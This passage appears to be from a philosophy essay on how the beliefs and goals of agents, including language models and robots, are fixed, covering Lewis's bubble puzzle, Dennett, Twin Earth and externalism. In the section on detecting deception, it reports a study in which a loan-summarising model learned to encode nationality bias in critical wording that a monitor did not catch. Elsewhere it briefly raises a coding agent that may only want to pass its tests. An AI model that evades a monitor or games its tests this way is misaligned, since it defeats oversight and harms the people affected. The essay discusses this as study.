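Lewis sketched a much more disturbing tie in 1984, and Williams worked it out in detail. Karl sees a pile of banknotes on the far end of a seesaw, out of reach. If he hits the near end, the notes will fly into the air and he can catch them. He hits it, as he would in any similar situation. The natural explanation is that Karl believes he lives in an ordinary world, wants to be rich in it, and expects to become rich by hitting the seesaw.

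On the deviant interpretation, Karl believes that he lives in a bubble, where everything within a few hundred miles of him behaves as usual and nothing exists beyond that. He wants to be rich in a bubble world, but doesn't care whether he is rich or poor in an ordinary world, because he is almost certain that he isn't in one. He still expects to become rich by hitting the seesaw, so he hits it.

The same method can reinterpret everything else Karl does. An interpreter can pair each ordinary world with a bubble world that matches it inside the bubble. Everything Karl perceives and does is inside the bubble, so he has the same evidence and performs the same acts in both worlds of a pair. The interpreter can therefore swap the two worlds' probabilities and utilities without changing how Karl should act or respond to new evidence.

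Whether every such exchange works depends on which theory of rational choice we use. Evidential decision theory weights the outcomes of an act by how probable they are given that Karl performs it. Causal decision theory starts with the probability of each background condition, such as whether Karl lives in a bubble, and doesn't adjust it for his act, because he can't affect the condition. Suppose there are only four possible worlds. Each entry in the table gives a world's probability, then its utility.

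| | Ordinary interpretation | After exchanging the two worlds where he hits | After exchanging both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world, hits | 0.49, 10 | 0.01, −100 | 0.01, −100 |
| Bubble world, hits | 0.01, −100 | 0.49, 10 | 0.49, 10 |
| Ordinary world, doesn't hit | 0.49, 0 | 0.49, 0 | 0.01, −50 |
| Bubble world, doesn't hit | 0.01, −50 | 0.01, −50 | 0.49, 0 |
| Evidential value of hitting and of not hitting | 7.8 and −1 | 7.8 and −1 | 7.8 and −1 |
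| Causal value of hitting and of not hitting | 7.8 and −1 | −45 and −25 | 7.8 and −1 |

In the middle column, the interpreter has exchanged only one pair. Evidential decision theory still recommends hitting the seesaw, but causal decision theory no longer does, because the probability of a bubble has risen from 0.02 to 0.5 and Karl would be risking −100. Williams notes that Lewis's sketch relied on exchanges of single pairs, although Lewis favoured causal decision theory. In the last column, the interpreter has exchanged everything at once. The probability of a bubble is 0.98, and both theories recommend what they did at the start. Williams proves that an exchange of this kind always works, so the puzzle remains under either theory.

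Theorems like Savage's, which recover an agent's probabilities from its choices, don't help here because they assume a far wider range of choices than anyone has. For example, the agent would have to be able to choose whether a fly on Alpha Centauri collapses.

The size of the bubble depends on what counts as perceiving and acting. If a woman on a mountaintop directly sees the stars, and the avalanche she starts is part of her immediate action, her bubble must include the stars and the houses the avalanche smashes. If people directly perceive only their own sensations, the bubble contains only those sensations, and their behaviour does not determine whether they have any thoughts about physical objects.

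If every interpretation that makes Karl rational is equally correct, it is indeterminate whether he believes in the ordinary world or the bubble. There would also be no fact about whether astronomers were thinking about the early universe or only about a local region that looks as if it had such a history. Williams thinks some indeterminacy in belief is plausible, but not this much.

### Principles that would exclude the bubble

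Lewis's version of charity directly rules out the interpretation that Karl believes in the bubble. Nothing in his experience suggests that the world stops a few hundred miles away, so it would be unreasonable for him to believe that it does.

This account implies that having beliefs about distant things requires sound inductive reasoning. Chalmers doubts this in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*. We can easily imagine people who never learn from experience, or who have no moral sense, and we could interpret them if we met them. We would find it much harder to imagine someone who rejects the simplest deductions or acts against their own ends. Chalmers concludes that deduction and means-end reasoning matter far more to mental content than induction or morality does.

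A defender of charity can accept that such people exist. Someone who never learns from experience will behave oddly, which gives even a charitable interpreter a reason to call them irrational. Karl's behaviour provides no such reason. The interpreter then uses charity only to choose between interpretations that fit the behaviour equally well. On this view, nobody could believe in the bubble while being disposed to act exactly like the rest of us, but such a person isn't obviously impossible.

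In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis added the principle that some properties are more natural than others and an interpreter should prefer contents that involve the natural ones. His example of an unnatural content is the desire for a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case for a life that lasts an even number of weeks. A woman who knows she was born on a Tuesday would act the same way with this desire as with a simple desire for a long life, but the simple desire is the better interpretation. A world that stops at an arbitrary boundary around Karl seems unnatural in a similar way.

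Williams explains that a property is more natural the more directly one can define it in terms of microphysical properties. Philosophers have mostly applied this idea to language, where an interpreter assigns a property to each word. It is much harder to apply to thoughts unless they also have word-like parts.

In *The Metaphysics of Representation*, Williams (2021) proposes that perceptions get their content from their biological function and that, given this content, the correct interpretation of someone's beliefs and desires is the one that makes the person most rational. Being rational includes believing what the evidence supports as well as choosing suitable means. Pautz illustrates the theory with Sally, an ancestor without language who sees a ripe tomato and picks it to eat. Her behaviour would also fit a belief that there is a chunk of mud in front of her and a desire to eat mud.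 On Williams's theory, this interpretation is wrong because she sees something red and round, which gives her a reason to believe that a tomato is there and no reason to believe that mud is.

Chalmers thinks the content of perception can solve the bubble puzzle without appealing to inductive or moral rationality. Suppose Karl perceives things up to 100 metres away and can see that two of them are a metre apart. If he can use the same concept of a metre in thought, he can think there are objects 200 metres away, and this thought is about something outside his bubble. The solution requires perceptions and thoughts to have parts that correspond to each other, so it relies on Karl's internal organisation as well as his behaviour.

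Pautz objects to theories that require beliefs to match separate internal states. Imagine an early human who has a distinct brain state for each belief, and a twin with the same experiences and dispositions whose brain is a network that can't be divided into such states. If one person switched between the two kinds of brain every hour, he would never notice a difference. Pautz finds it implausible that he would gain or lose all his beliefs with each switch.

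Some of these principles transfer to a machine better than others. Naturalness isn't defined in terms of human needs, but it could favour the wrong content. The electrical state of a memory cell that records an agent's reward may be closer to microphysics than a satisfied customer is, but that alone is no reason to think the agent wants to change the cell. Chalmers's solution might work for a robot with cameras, but it helps less with a model that receives only text, because such a model has no perception of distance for its thoughts to draw on. Williams acknowledges that applying his theory to an alien would require an account of alien rationality that we don't have.

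Charity about beliefs is easier to extend to AI systems than charity about desires. Evidence for distant stars is evidence for anyone, so a model trained on astronomy books ought to believe in the stars too. This excludes the bubble interpretation, which requires the strange belief as well as the strange desire. But charity about beliefs can't separate interpretations that differ only in the goals they attribute. A coding agent may want its program to work or only want the program to pass its tests, and both goals may fit the same true beliefs. Dennett's rule for desires is to attribute the ones a system ought to have. He trusts the rule for people because evolution designed them to want what they ought to want, but an interpreter can't apply it to a machine without knowing what the machine ought to want.

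### When two interpretations tie

Dennett accepts that two rival interpretations of a person may be about equally good and better than any others anyone can devise. People in two cultures might attribute different beliefs to the same man because they have different interests. How well each set of beliefs predicted his behaviour would still be an objective fact, and finding one pattern in his behaviour doesn't rule out finding another. Dennett thinks no further fact makes either set the true one.

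A realist would say that the man must have one set of beliefs or the other, and that with enough knowledge of his brain, scientists could find out whether he believes there is milk in the fridge. Dennett compares a belief, on this view, to a virus, which a patient either has or doesn't have, whatever the doctors think. Two equally predictive interpretations would then be like two diagnoses that fit the same symptoms.

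Dennett replies that the realist treats two claims as one. One is that people's behaviour contains a real pattern, which we describe with beliefs and desires. The other is that the brain contains a matching pattern that produces the behaviour, with a separate state for each belief. Dennett expects some version of the claim about the brain to be true, but thinks it needs separate evidence. If it is true, the realist can use it to choose between some interpretations that fit the behaviour equally well.

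Some ties between interpretations seem harmless. Dennett imagines a customer who orders baked beans and a waiter who asks how many. The customer never wanted a particular number of beans, so any answer would express a more precise desire than the one he had. Dennett thinks language often forces people to be precise in this way. Chatbots also answer in exact sentences, so a user can easily credit them with beliefs more exact than the rest of their behaviour supports.

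Dennett's concession is much harder to accept for the bubble, where the rival interpretations disagree about whether Karl has any beliefs about the wider world. They make the same predictions about his behaviour, so we can't choose between them by predictive success. Dennett could say that the bubble interpretation is useless in practice, because an interpreter has to work out the ordinary one first and then convert it. But he also insists that whether something is a believer doesn't depend on how clever the observer is, so it would be odd if what it believes depended on the observer's convenience.

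### Whether language models behave consistently enough

An interpretationist needs a system's behaviour to be organised enough to interpret. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine whether language models meet this condition. One doubt is that a model that only produces text can hardly act. They reply that a human whose whole life took place in text could still have beliefs and desires. They also cite experiments with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. An early version of ChatGPT tended to offer more as the proposer if it had played the responder first.

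Coding agents provide stronger evidence of beliefs and desires because they break a task into parts, write a plan, run tests and try something else when the plan fails. We naturally say that such an agent believes a certain file has a fault and wants to fix it. Goldstein and Levinstein urge caution because the user supplies the goal, the agent usually starts each session with no memory of the last one, and its behaviour may come from a mix of training, instructions and prompts that don't form a single set of desires.

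They think instability may be the most serious threat. A slight change in the wording of a question can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. They suggest two possible replies. Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a good poem. Or perhaps the model has one stable goal across all conversations, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe.

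Both replies can fit the same conversations. A model that plays chess well may want to win, or may want to please a user who enjoys a strong opponent. Games against users who would rather win could help separate these goals. The suggestion that the model is lying needs particular care, because if an interpreter can explain any inconsistency as a lie, the attributed belief fits whatever the model says and predicts nothing, like the desire to stay put attributed to the lectern. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open and call for tests of how stable a model's plans are when the prompt changes.

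### When both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain

Smith and colleagues are more pessimistic in their work on detecting deception. Like Dennett, they hold that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps us predict the system's behaviour. An observer can often infer a system's beliefs, desires or actions from the other two. We can do this with animals because their drives are familiar, but with a language model we often know only the actions.

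Smith and colleagues compare the claim that a language model wants to reduce its training loss, the measure of error that training minimises, to the claim that an animal wants to maximise its genetic fitness. Evolution favoured fitness, but an animal doesn't think about it when it looks for food. A model's beliefs are also hard to identify because they depend heavily on context. When a model says something false, the prompt may have changed its belief or led it to play a character, and testers can't easily distinguish either from a lie.

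Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. A second copy of the model read each summary and decided whether to grant the loan. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality openly. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups in more critical language. It may have planned to hide its reasons from the monitor, or it may only have acquired a habit of criticising certain applicants. Smith and colleagues suspect it was a habit, since the task was so narrow, but they say that only further investigation could show which explanation is right.

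One objection is that we know less about animals' goals than this comparison suggests. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a real mouse wants cheese in general, mozzarella or one brand of mozzarella, and whether it eats because it is hungry or to stop other mice from getting the food. Knowing that animals seek food doesn't answer these questions, but it does rule out the interpretation that the mouse hates food and always does the opposite of what it wants. For a language model, an observer may need further assumptions to rule out even that kind of interpretation.

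### Whether anyone can measure a goal objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure objectively how goal-directed a system is. They mainly criticise a measure of how well one can predict a system's decisions by supposing that it is optimising a given utility function. In a maze with no cheese, every route is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so looking for cheese is indistinguishable from wandering at random. The measure's inventors proved that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in that maze, so the score doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal.

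Adding a second mouse makes the problem harder. If one mouse sees the other moving away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the other is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on what it thinks the other is thinking, and the calculations soon become unmanageable.

Rajcic and Søgaard's most general objection is that, for any goal an observer can describe, a slightly more detailed one may fit the behaviour just as well. For example, a tennis player may want to win a match, or to win it in less than a certain time. They conclude that a score for goal-directedness describes how well a formal model fits a system rather than a property of the system itself.

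This conclusion is too strong if "objective" means independent of the observer's opinion. Once researchers have specified a utility function and a set of mazes, how well the function predicts the mouse's choices is a matter of fact, as Dennett says about the success of the intentional stance. The observer contributes the list of candidate goals. If "wants cheese" predicts a mouse's route through a hundred mazes and "wants to avoid cheese" does not, the difference is objective, even if no experiment has distinguished wanting cheese from wanting mozzarella. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that such measures can be useful if researchers are open about the assumptions behind them.

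### Undemanding beliefs

*Deflating Deflationism*, by Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), defends attributing some mental states to language models. It first considers the argument that models lack an ability if they fail at easy variations of a task. In one riddle, a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says of his injured son, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some language models gave this answer even when the riddle said the mother had died. People make similar mistakes when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Many answer "two", although they know it was Noah who took them. So failing one version of a task doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge or ability it requires.

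That is fair, but an interpreter can't excuse every failure in this way. The claim that a model has an ability but sometimes fails to use it should predict when the model will fail, because otherwise the claim fits every result equally well.

Grzankowski and colleagues argue that belief and desire may be fairly undemanding states. On one such account, a system believes something if it has an internal state with that content which plays the usual causal role of a belief, even if the system has no consciousness or emotion. They consider the objection that this makes their claim trivial, because anyone can define "belief" loosely enough for a language model to have some. They reply that the definition isn't arbitrary, because it picks out a simple but real kind of mental state, even if human beliefs involve more.

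The reply may show that a model has beliefs, but it doesn't help to decide what they are about. The definition requires a state "with that content", so the content must already be fixed before the definition can apply. Suppose one internal state leads a model to answer "his mother" whenever it receives the surgeon riddle. Calling that state a belief doesn't settle whether it represents that the surgeon is the boy's mother or only that people usually give this answer.

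## Letting the surroundings fix the content

The two greenhouse robots follow the same policy, but one has only ever poured liquid A and the other has only ever poured liquid B. Content externalists think that what a belief is about depends partly on the believer's surroundings or history, so a difference like this can give two systems beliefs about different things even if they are alike inside and behave alike.

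### Twin Earth

Putnam gave the best-known argument for this view in 1975. On Twin Earth, the liquid in the rivers and glasses looks, tastes and behaves like water, but it isn't H₂O. Putnam abbreviates its structure to XYZ. In 1750, before either planet has modern chemistry, a man called Oscar lives on Earth and his duplicate lives on Twin Earth. Each calls his local liquid "water". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* presents the argument roughly as follows.

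1. Oscar and his twin are the same inside and have always behaved in the same way.
2. When Oscar says "water", he refers to H₂O. If someone secretly gave him a glass of XYZ and he called it water, he would be wrong, although nobody alive in 1750 could show it.
3. For the same reason, his twin's word "water" refers to XYZ.
4. So a speaker's internal state and behaviour do not determine what the speaker's words refer to.
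5. Oscar's belief that water is wet is about the liquid his word refers to, and the same goes for his twin.
6. So the two men have beliefs with different contents.

Putnam argued for the first four steps, and Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge soon extended the argument to beliefs. To support step 2, Putnam suggested that "water" involves a hidden kind of pointing. The word applies to whatever has the same underlying structure as the liquid around here, even if people take centuries to discover that structure.

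Eddy Zemach objected that nobody in 1750 could have singled out H₂O by pointing at a lake, so Putnam had stipulated that the word referred to it. If Zemach is right, Oscar's word may have applied to both liquids, in which case the twins believed the same thing. Their belief would then be like that of the dog who can think only that its owner or someone just like the owner has arrived. Philosophers who tested such thought experiments on other people found that intuitions differ, so externalists can't assume that everyone accepts step 2.

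Step 1 needs a small correction. Human bodies are mostly water, so Oscar's twin, whose body would contain XYZ instead, can't be his exact physical duplicate. In *Twenty-First Excursus*, Chalmers requires only that twins have the same conscious experiences and functional organisation, meaning the pattern by which inputs and internal states lead to outputs and further states. Two copies of a program can have the same functional organisation even if they run on different chips.

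### A difference in the community

In 1979 Burge described a case in which two men live among the same substances. Bert has many true beliefs about arthritis, but he also thinks he has it in his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis affects only the joints. Ernie is physically just like Bert and has always behaved like him, but he grew up in a community where people use the word "arthritis" for a disease of the joints and muscles. When Ernie tells his doctor he has arthritis in his thigh, the doctor doesn't correct him.

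Burge concludes that Bert has a false belief about arthritis, while Ernie has a belief about some other disease and may well be right. The difference comes entirely from how other people use the word. Burge thought the argument worked equally well with words for artefacts, colours, social roles and much else, so it applies to far more beliefs than those about natural substances.

Kent Bach and others reply that Bert doesn't have the doctor's concept. They take his odd conclusions about the disease as evidence that he has a concept of his own, which covers thighs as well as joints. Tim Crane adds that Bert and Ernie have the same dispositions to behave, and infers that their beliefs have the same content. This inference can't persuade Burge, because it assumes that behaviour fixes content, which he denies.

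Bach's reply is stronger, but he has to explain why Bert would normally accept the doctor's correction instead of insisting that he meant something else. Bert apparently tries to use the word as others do, which philosophers call deference. Ernie would defer to his doctor too, but he and Bert defer to different communities, so the same disposition can lead to different contents.

### Whether the twins really behave alike

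Externalists can say that Oscar and his twin behave differently unless behaviour means output alone, since one drinks H₂O and the other drinks XYZ. A behaviourist could then accept that the twins have different beliefs and explain this by their different acts.

Chalmers, in *The Components of Content*, shows why the fuller description gives the behaviourist little help. If Oscar's twin were standing in Oscar's kitchen, he would drink H₂O. What he drinks depends on what is in the glass, so an observer can't tell from it whether he is thinking about H₂O or XYZ. Other descriptions of his behaviour do depend on what he is thinking about. On the externalist account, the twin would still be looking for XYZ after someone secretly moved him to Earth. But an observer can describe him that way only after deciding that his thoughts are about XYZ, so the description can't be evidence that they are.

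Externalists also can't assume that systems with the same internal state will move in the same way. Chalmers discusses a case by Justin Fisher in which one species evolves under pulses of cosmic rays that arrive every hundredth of a second, and its members' brains need the pulses to work, while another species evolves without the rays. For a moment, members of the two species could have physically identical brains while one drives down a road and the other plays the saxophone. Chalmers accepts that their mental lives would differ, so he requires twins to share their dispositions as well as their physical state. Similarly, a file of network weights has no behaviour until a program runs it, and different programs could run the same file differently.

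### Whether wide content can explain what anyone does

Philosophers call content wide if it depends on the surroundings and narrow if it depends only on the internal state. Fodor and McGinn objected that wide content has no place in scientific psychology. A psychologist would cite the same mental cause to explain why Oscar and his twin each reach for a glass. The chemical difference between the liquids never affects either man's movements, so it seems irrelevant to the explanation.

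Burge and others reply that even if the immediate causes of behaviour are inside the head, psychologists still have good reason to classify mental states by their relations to things outside it. Some externalists add that these relations may affect behaviour indirectly.

Chalmers varies one kind of content while keeping the other fixed. Suppose his trousers catch fire and a friend sees it. Both men then believe that those trousers are on fire, so their beliefs share a wide content, but only Chalmers jumps into a river. Conversely, suppose Cary Grant was a hoax by animators and the press. Chalmers's thoughts about Grant would be about nobody, but he would behave just as he would if Grant were real.

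This argument is hard to rebut when the aim is to predict a system's outputs. Externalists begin with twins whose outputs never differ, so content that differs between the twins can't help anyone predict those outputs. Wide content is still useful for other purposes. Chalmers thinks it helps explain communication, because when a man says he has a cold and his friend believes him, the two come to share a wide content, even though one thinks "I have a cold" and the other thinks "he has a cold".

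### What narrow content might be

Oscar and his twin must share a narrow content, but it must also be about the world in some way. In the 1980s Fodor proposed that a narrow content is a rule for getting from a thinker's surroundings to a wide content. The twins' shared rule gives a belief about H₂O on Earth and a belief about XYZ on Twin Earth. The rule itself is neither true nor false, much like the sentence "the A is too F" before A and F are filled in.

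Chalmers wants a narrow content that can be true or false without this further step. He identifies it with the way a thought divides up the possibilities that a thinker can't rule out by reasoning alone. The thought that water is H₂O is true if the lakes around the thinker turn out to contain H₂O, and false if they turn out to contain XYZ. Oscar and his twin would both draw these conclusions, so their thoughts have the same narrow content. Each possibility also specifies where the thinker is, since a universe might contain both planets. The method also works for Bert and Ernie, each of whom has a thought about whatever disease the people around him call "arthritis".

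In *Beyond Belief*, Dennett suggested describing narrow content by a "notional world", the environment or class of environments that best suits an organism as it is now. Oscar and his twin share a notional world because each would do equally well on either planet. By this standard, the simple thermostat's notional world includes the room, the tank and the train, so it does not count as having beliefs about rooms in particular. Chalmers objects that how well an environment suits an organism often doesn't reflect what the organism believes. A pessimist may do best in a world where things go better than she expects, and her beliefs about distant galaxies may make no difference to how she fares anywhere.

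Stalnaker's *Assertion Revisited* raises two problems for the idea that content is narrow, meaning that it depends only on what is inside the thinker. The first is that almost no two people would share a belief. The astronomer Leverrier might have used "Neptune" for whatever planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus, while his wife used it for whatever he was looking for. They would then have had different narrow contents whenever they talked about Neptune. Stalnaker thinks that even a small change in someone's overall theory would change the content of all their beliefs.

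The second problem is that narrow content seems too indirect. Gareth Evans introduced the name "Julius" for whoever invented the zip. Someone who knows only this can say that Julius was born in Minsk, but in a clear sense doesn't know who Julius is. Stalnaker argues that on the internalist view our grasp of everything is like our grasp of Julius. We could then think that whatever plays the role of water is on the floor, but we could never think simply that water is on the floor.

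Internalists might accept this consequence for a machine even if they resist it for themselves. Both greenhouse robots would then believe that the liquid in the can revives plants, and there would be no further question of whether they mean A or B. But this settles only cases involving twins. The woman and the neighbour who take their umbrellas for different reasons have different internal states, so a theory of narrow content can allow that they have different beliefs even though they make the same choices. An observer still can't tell from behaviour alone which belief either of them has.

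### A robot that leaves its simulator

Putnam applied his argument to scepticism about the external world in *Reason, Truth, and History* (1981). He imagined brains that have always floated in vats of nutrients while a computer supplies all their experiences. When such a brain thinks "there is a tree", no tree has ever affected its use of the word. Putnam concluded that its thought is about trees in the computer's image, or the electronic states that produce them, rather than real trees, and may well be true.

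Suppose engineers train a control program for a warehouse robot entirely in a simulator. The simulator keeps a record of each crate and uses these records to calculate the images the program receives. Whenever a crate appears ahead, the program enters an internal state, K, which makes it lift the crate. The engineers then copy the program into a real robot, whose cameras and motors match the simulation so well that the program's inputs and outputs stay the same.

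Before the move, only simulated crates have produced K. By Putnam's reasoning, the program believes that there is a simulated crate ahead, and it is right. It has no beliefs about wooden crates, so it isn't mistaken about them.

The robot's beliefs just after the move depend on how quickly content changes. Philosophers discuss this with imaginary cases in which people move between Earth and Twin Earth without realising it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Burge's view that a sudden switch would not usually change someone's thoughts at once, because new contents depend on dealings with new objects over time. On that view, the robot spends its first night falsely believing that there are simulated crates ahead of it, yet it lifts every real crate successfully. Kevin Falvey and Joseph Owens hold instead that thoughts always depend on the thinker's current environment, so the robot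 would be thinking about real crates from the start.

A third possibility arises if the program follows written instructions such as "fetch the crate". The engineers who supplied the word "crate" use it for real crates. If the program can defer to them, as Bert defers to his doctor, its word may have referred to real crates even in the simulator. If so, its belief that a crate was ahead was false throughout training and became true on the night of the move.

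| Time | Burge's slow switching | Content follows current surroundings | Content borrowed from the engineers' word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | Simulated crate ahead: true | Simulated crate ahead: true | Real crate ahead: false |
| Just after | Simulated crate ahead: false | Real crate ahead: true | Real crate ahead: true |
| Years later | Real crate ahead: true | Real crate ahead: true | Real crate ahead: true |

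Nothing in the robot's behaviour supports one column of the table over the others. An engineer who knows the whole history of the program would still need to know which version of externalism is correct to work out what the robot believes. If none is correct, it is indeterminate whether the robot's belief just after the move is about real or simulated crates.

The last entry for slow switching is also less secure for a machine than for a person. People who have moved to Twin Earth keep learning and form memories of XYZ, but a frozen program that stores no memories is exactly the same after five years as it was on the first night. Five years of contact with real crates may still change what K is about. But if K's content comes from training, that content will stay the same until someone retrains the program.

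Even if the robot could report its thoughts, asking it wouldn't reveal the change, because it would say "I believe there is a crate ahead" both before and after the move. Burge argues that such reports are accurate in a limited way, because a thought about one's own thought takes its content from the thought it is about. The report would change meaning along with the belief, so it would be true each time, but the robot could never notice the change. Paul Boghossian concluded from such cases that if externalism is true, people don't know their own thoughts as well as they suppose.

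### Reading beliefs from inside a network

Researchers who study a network's internal activity face the same difficulty. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers proposes "thought logging", a long-term project to build a tool that lists an AI system's beliefs, goals and similar states as they occur. An entry for a chess program might record the goal of winning and a probability of 0.8 that a certain move will lead to a win. If externalism is true, no tool that examines only the network could produce a complete log, because the same computation could occur in systems with different beliefs.

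Chalmers describes three ways to deal with this. Researchers could give the tool information about the environment as well as the network, though it isn't clear in advance which facts it would need, and some of them may be unknown. They could instead log only narrow content, which he thinks is enough for many purposes. Or they could use facts about the environment where they have them and otherwise substitute a description, such as "the clear liquid around here" for "water".

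The third option would work well for the warehouse robot's ordinary duties. A log entry such as "a box of the usual kind is ahead" would be equally useful in the simulator and the warehouse. But several such descriptions are possible, and the differences between them could matter if the robot ever learned that it had trained in a simulator. Of two robots with the same record of lifting, one might conclude that the crates it trained on weren't crates at all, and the other that some crates are made of data. A log based on narrow content ought to include this untested difference, and the engineers would have to find it without waiting for the robot to learn about its training.

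### Words that come with a history

Language models seem easier to interpret because they use our words. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) consider the objection that a model trained only on text receives only strings of symbols, which can't connect its words to things. They compare ants that happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand with Luke, who is taking a logic class and texts the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the theorem.

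A speaker called Luke might know of Peano only from one mistaken sentence, so that his only substantial belief about Peano is really true of Gödel. His word "Peano" still refers to Peano, because he picked it up from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a speaker's word can refer to a thing even if the speaker has no knowledge or experience of it. A model's training text has the same kind of history as the sentence Luke read, so the model's words may refer too, if the model counts as part of our linguistic community.

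They leave open whether it does. To make the idea plausible, they imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and communicates only through a text screen. If Izzy learned to use the screen well, most people would accept that his word "Peano" referred to Peano. But Izzy is a human with his own desires and intentions, and it is hard to tell how much that judgement depends on his being an ordinary person apart from his isolation.

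The philosopher Saul Kripke, whose work inspired this approach, thought that intentions were necessary. On his account, people first attach a name to something, and the name is then passed from person to person. Each new user must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. Someone who hears of Napoleon and gives that name to a pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition.

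Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes that language models have no mental states and argues that their words refer anyway. Koch points out that Kripke's condition could require an intention to use the name as others do, or only the absence of an intention to use it differently. A system without intentions satisfies the second reading. So does a photocopier, and the words on a photocopy do refer, so the comparison is consistent with Koch's claim but shows that the claim implies little about the machine.

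### Whether the words mean anything without an intention

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that language models' outputs are meaningless because the models lack the necessary intentions. Their simplest example is the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window". Sita says this because she believes the animal is stuck there, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes she means that. Most people would still judge that she said something false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer that her intention determined which kind of bat she was talking about, and that if a language model produces the same sentence with no intention, nothing determines what it means.

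They extend the argument to words that aren't ambiguous. Marks and sounds have no meaning in themselves, and many conventions could give them one. A speaker's intention helps to select the convention, such as whether "boot" is the British word for part of a car or the Canadian word for footwear. They accept that people can still learn truths from a chatbot's text.

The example of Sita shows that an intention can override the context. Context may still matter when there is no such intention. If a model writes three paragraphs about caves and then mentions a bat, the surrounding text may be enough to make the word refer to the animal. Alternatively, the model might have internal states that distinguish the two kinds of bat and help determine which one the word refers to, as an intention would.

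In *On the referential capacity of language models*, a 2024 reply to Mandelkern and Linzen, Baggio and Murphy reject the idea that words refer at all. On their view, people refer, using words that trigger concepts in their minds. The ants' trail and Luke's message give a reader the same marks to interpret, and the difference lies in what the reader assumes about where the marks came from. They also complain that names and substances are a narrow class of examples. It is much less clear what causal history could attach "democracy" to its meaning, or what "here" refers to when a language model says it.

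Yet they want to be able to say that a model's biography of Peano contains errors, which would be difficult if "Peano" in the biography referred to nobody. One idea they consider is that the characters a model plays belong to our linguistic community, but the model itself does not.

### Where the history of a word runs out

Gary Ostertag's objection in *Language Models and Externalism* (2025) applies to externalist theories well beyond language models. Ostertag observes that an explanation usually answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?" The history of the word "water" explains why it refers to H₂O rather than XYZ on Earth, because people there have dealt with H₂O and never with XYZ. But that history doesn't explain why the word refers to H₂O rather than oxygen, because every encounter with H₂O was also an encounter with oxygen.

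An externalist might appeal to chemists, who would apply the word "water" to a pure sample of H₂O but not to one of oxygen. Ostertag replies that even chemists vary what they count as water with their purpose. A chemist who wants a warm water bath will accept the usual mixture of isotopes, while one doing a sensitive study of reaction rates may not. Anyone who appeals to experts also has to explain how ordinary speakers defer to the right uses of the word and not to others. That explanation seems to rely on the intentions and abilities that history was supposed to replace.

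The same problem arises for systems that don't use words. A thermostat's wiring connects it to a living room and not to a water tank. But whenever the room has cooled the sensor, so has the air touching the sensor. Surroundings can exclude a rival content that was somewhere else, such as XYZ or the tank, but they can't by themselves exclude one that was present on every occasion, such as the oxygen or the nearby air. This is also why they can't exclude Quine's attached rabbit parts, which were there whenever the rabbit was.

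### Names that a model invents

Models sometimes use words whose meaning they can't have inherited from earlier use. Suppose a coding agent writes a function, gives it a name nobody has used before, "tidy_orders", and later reports that tidy_orders has a bug. The report seems to be about that function, and a programmer can check whether it is true.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, raise the novel reference problem for the view that language models are like libraries, which pass on what people have written but create no content of their own. They think this view can explain how a new sentence gets its meaning from old words, but that it is harder to explain how a new name comes to stand for a new thing. A librarian could introduce such a name by intending it to stand for something, and a model could do the same if it had intentions.

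Interpretationists can attribute this intention to the model if doing so explains its behaviour well. This would account for the new name, but the words would then get their content from the model's mind, so they couldn't provide independent evidence of what the intention is about. An interpreter still has to decide whether the model meant the function itself or the text in the file that defines it.

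### What a word refers to and what a system believes

Even if every word in a model's output refers to something definite, the model may not have the belief that the sentence expresses. A recording of someone talking about Peano contains a word that refers to him, but the recording has no beliefs about him. Mandelkern and Linzen, like Koch, draw conclusions only about what words refer to and leave aside what a model itself refers to.

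People can also pass on a content that they don't fully grasp. In another of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples, Sita overhears the sentence about the bat without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant, then tells someone else that, according to a person she overheard, a bat is stuck in the window. Her words take their meaning from the first speaker. If that speaker meant the animal, her report is about an animal, but she doesn't believe an animal is stuck there. She believes only that someone said something of the sort.

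A language model may often be in Sita's position. When it answers the surgeon riddle with "his mother", the words are about a woman and her son, even if the state that produced them represents only what people usually say. Chalmers says it is tricky to decide whether a language model's attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world. But he thinks the meanings it arguably inherits with its language make it easier to represent the world.

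Inherited meaning belongs first to the words, so something else has to connect the model's internal states to the things the words refer to. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that text can provide part of this connection because the people who wrote it were responding to the world. They also require that training preserved the internal state because the information it carried helped the model succeed.

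## Letting training history fix the content

Coelho Mollo and Millière's condition adds the reason why a system has its internal states, which is missing from a description of its present surroundings. Frogs have brains that respond to flies because frogs with such brains ate better and left more offspring. A network recognises stop signs because its training kept the settings that produced correct answers. Several theories are attempts to derive content from this kind of history.

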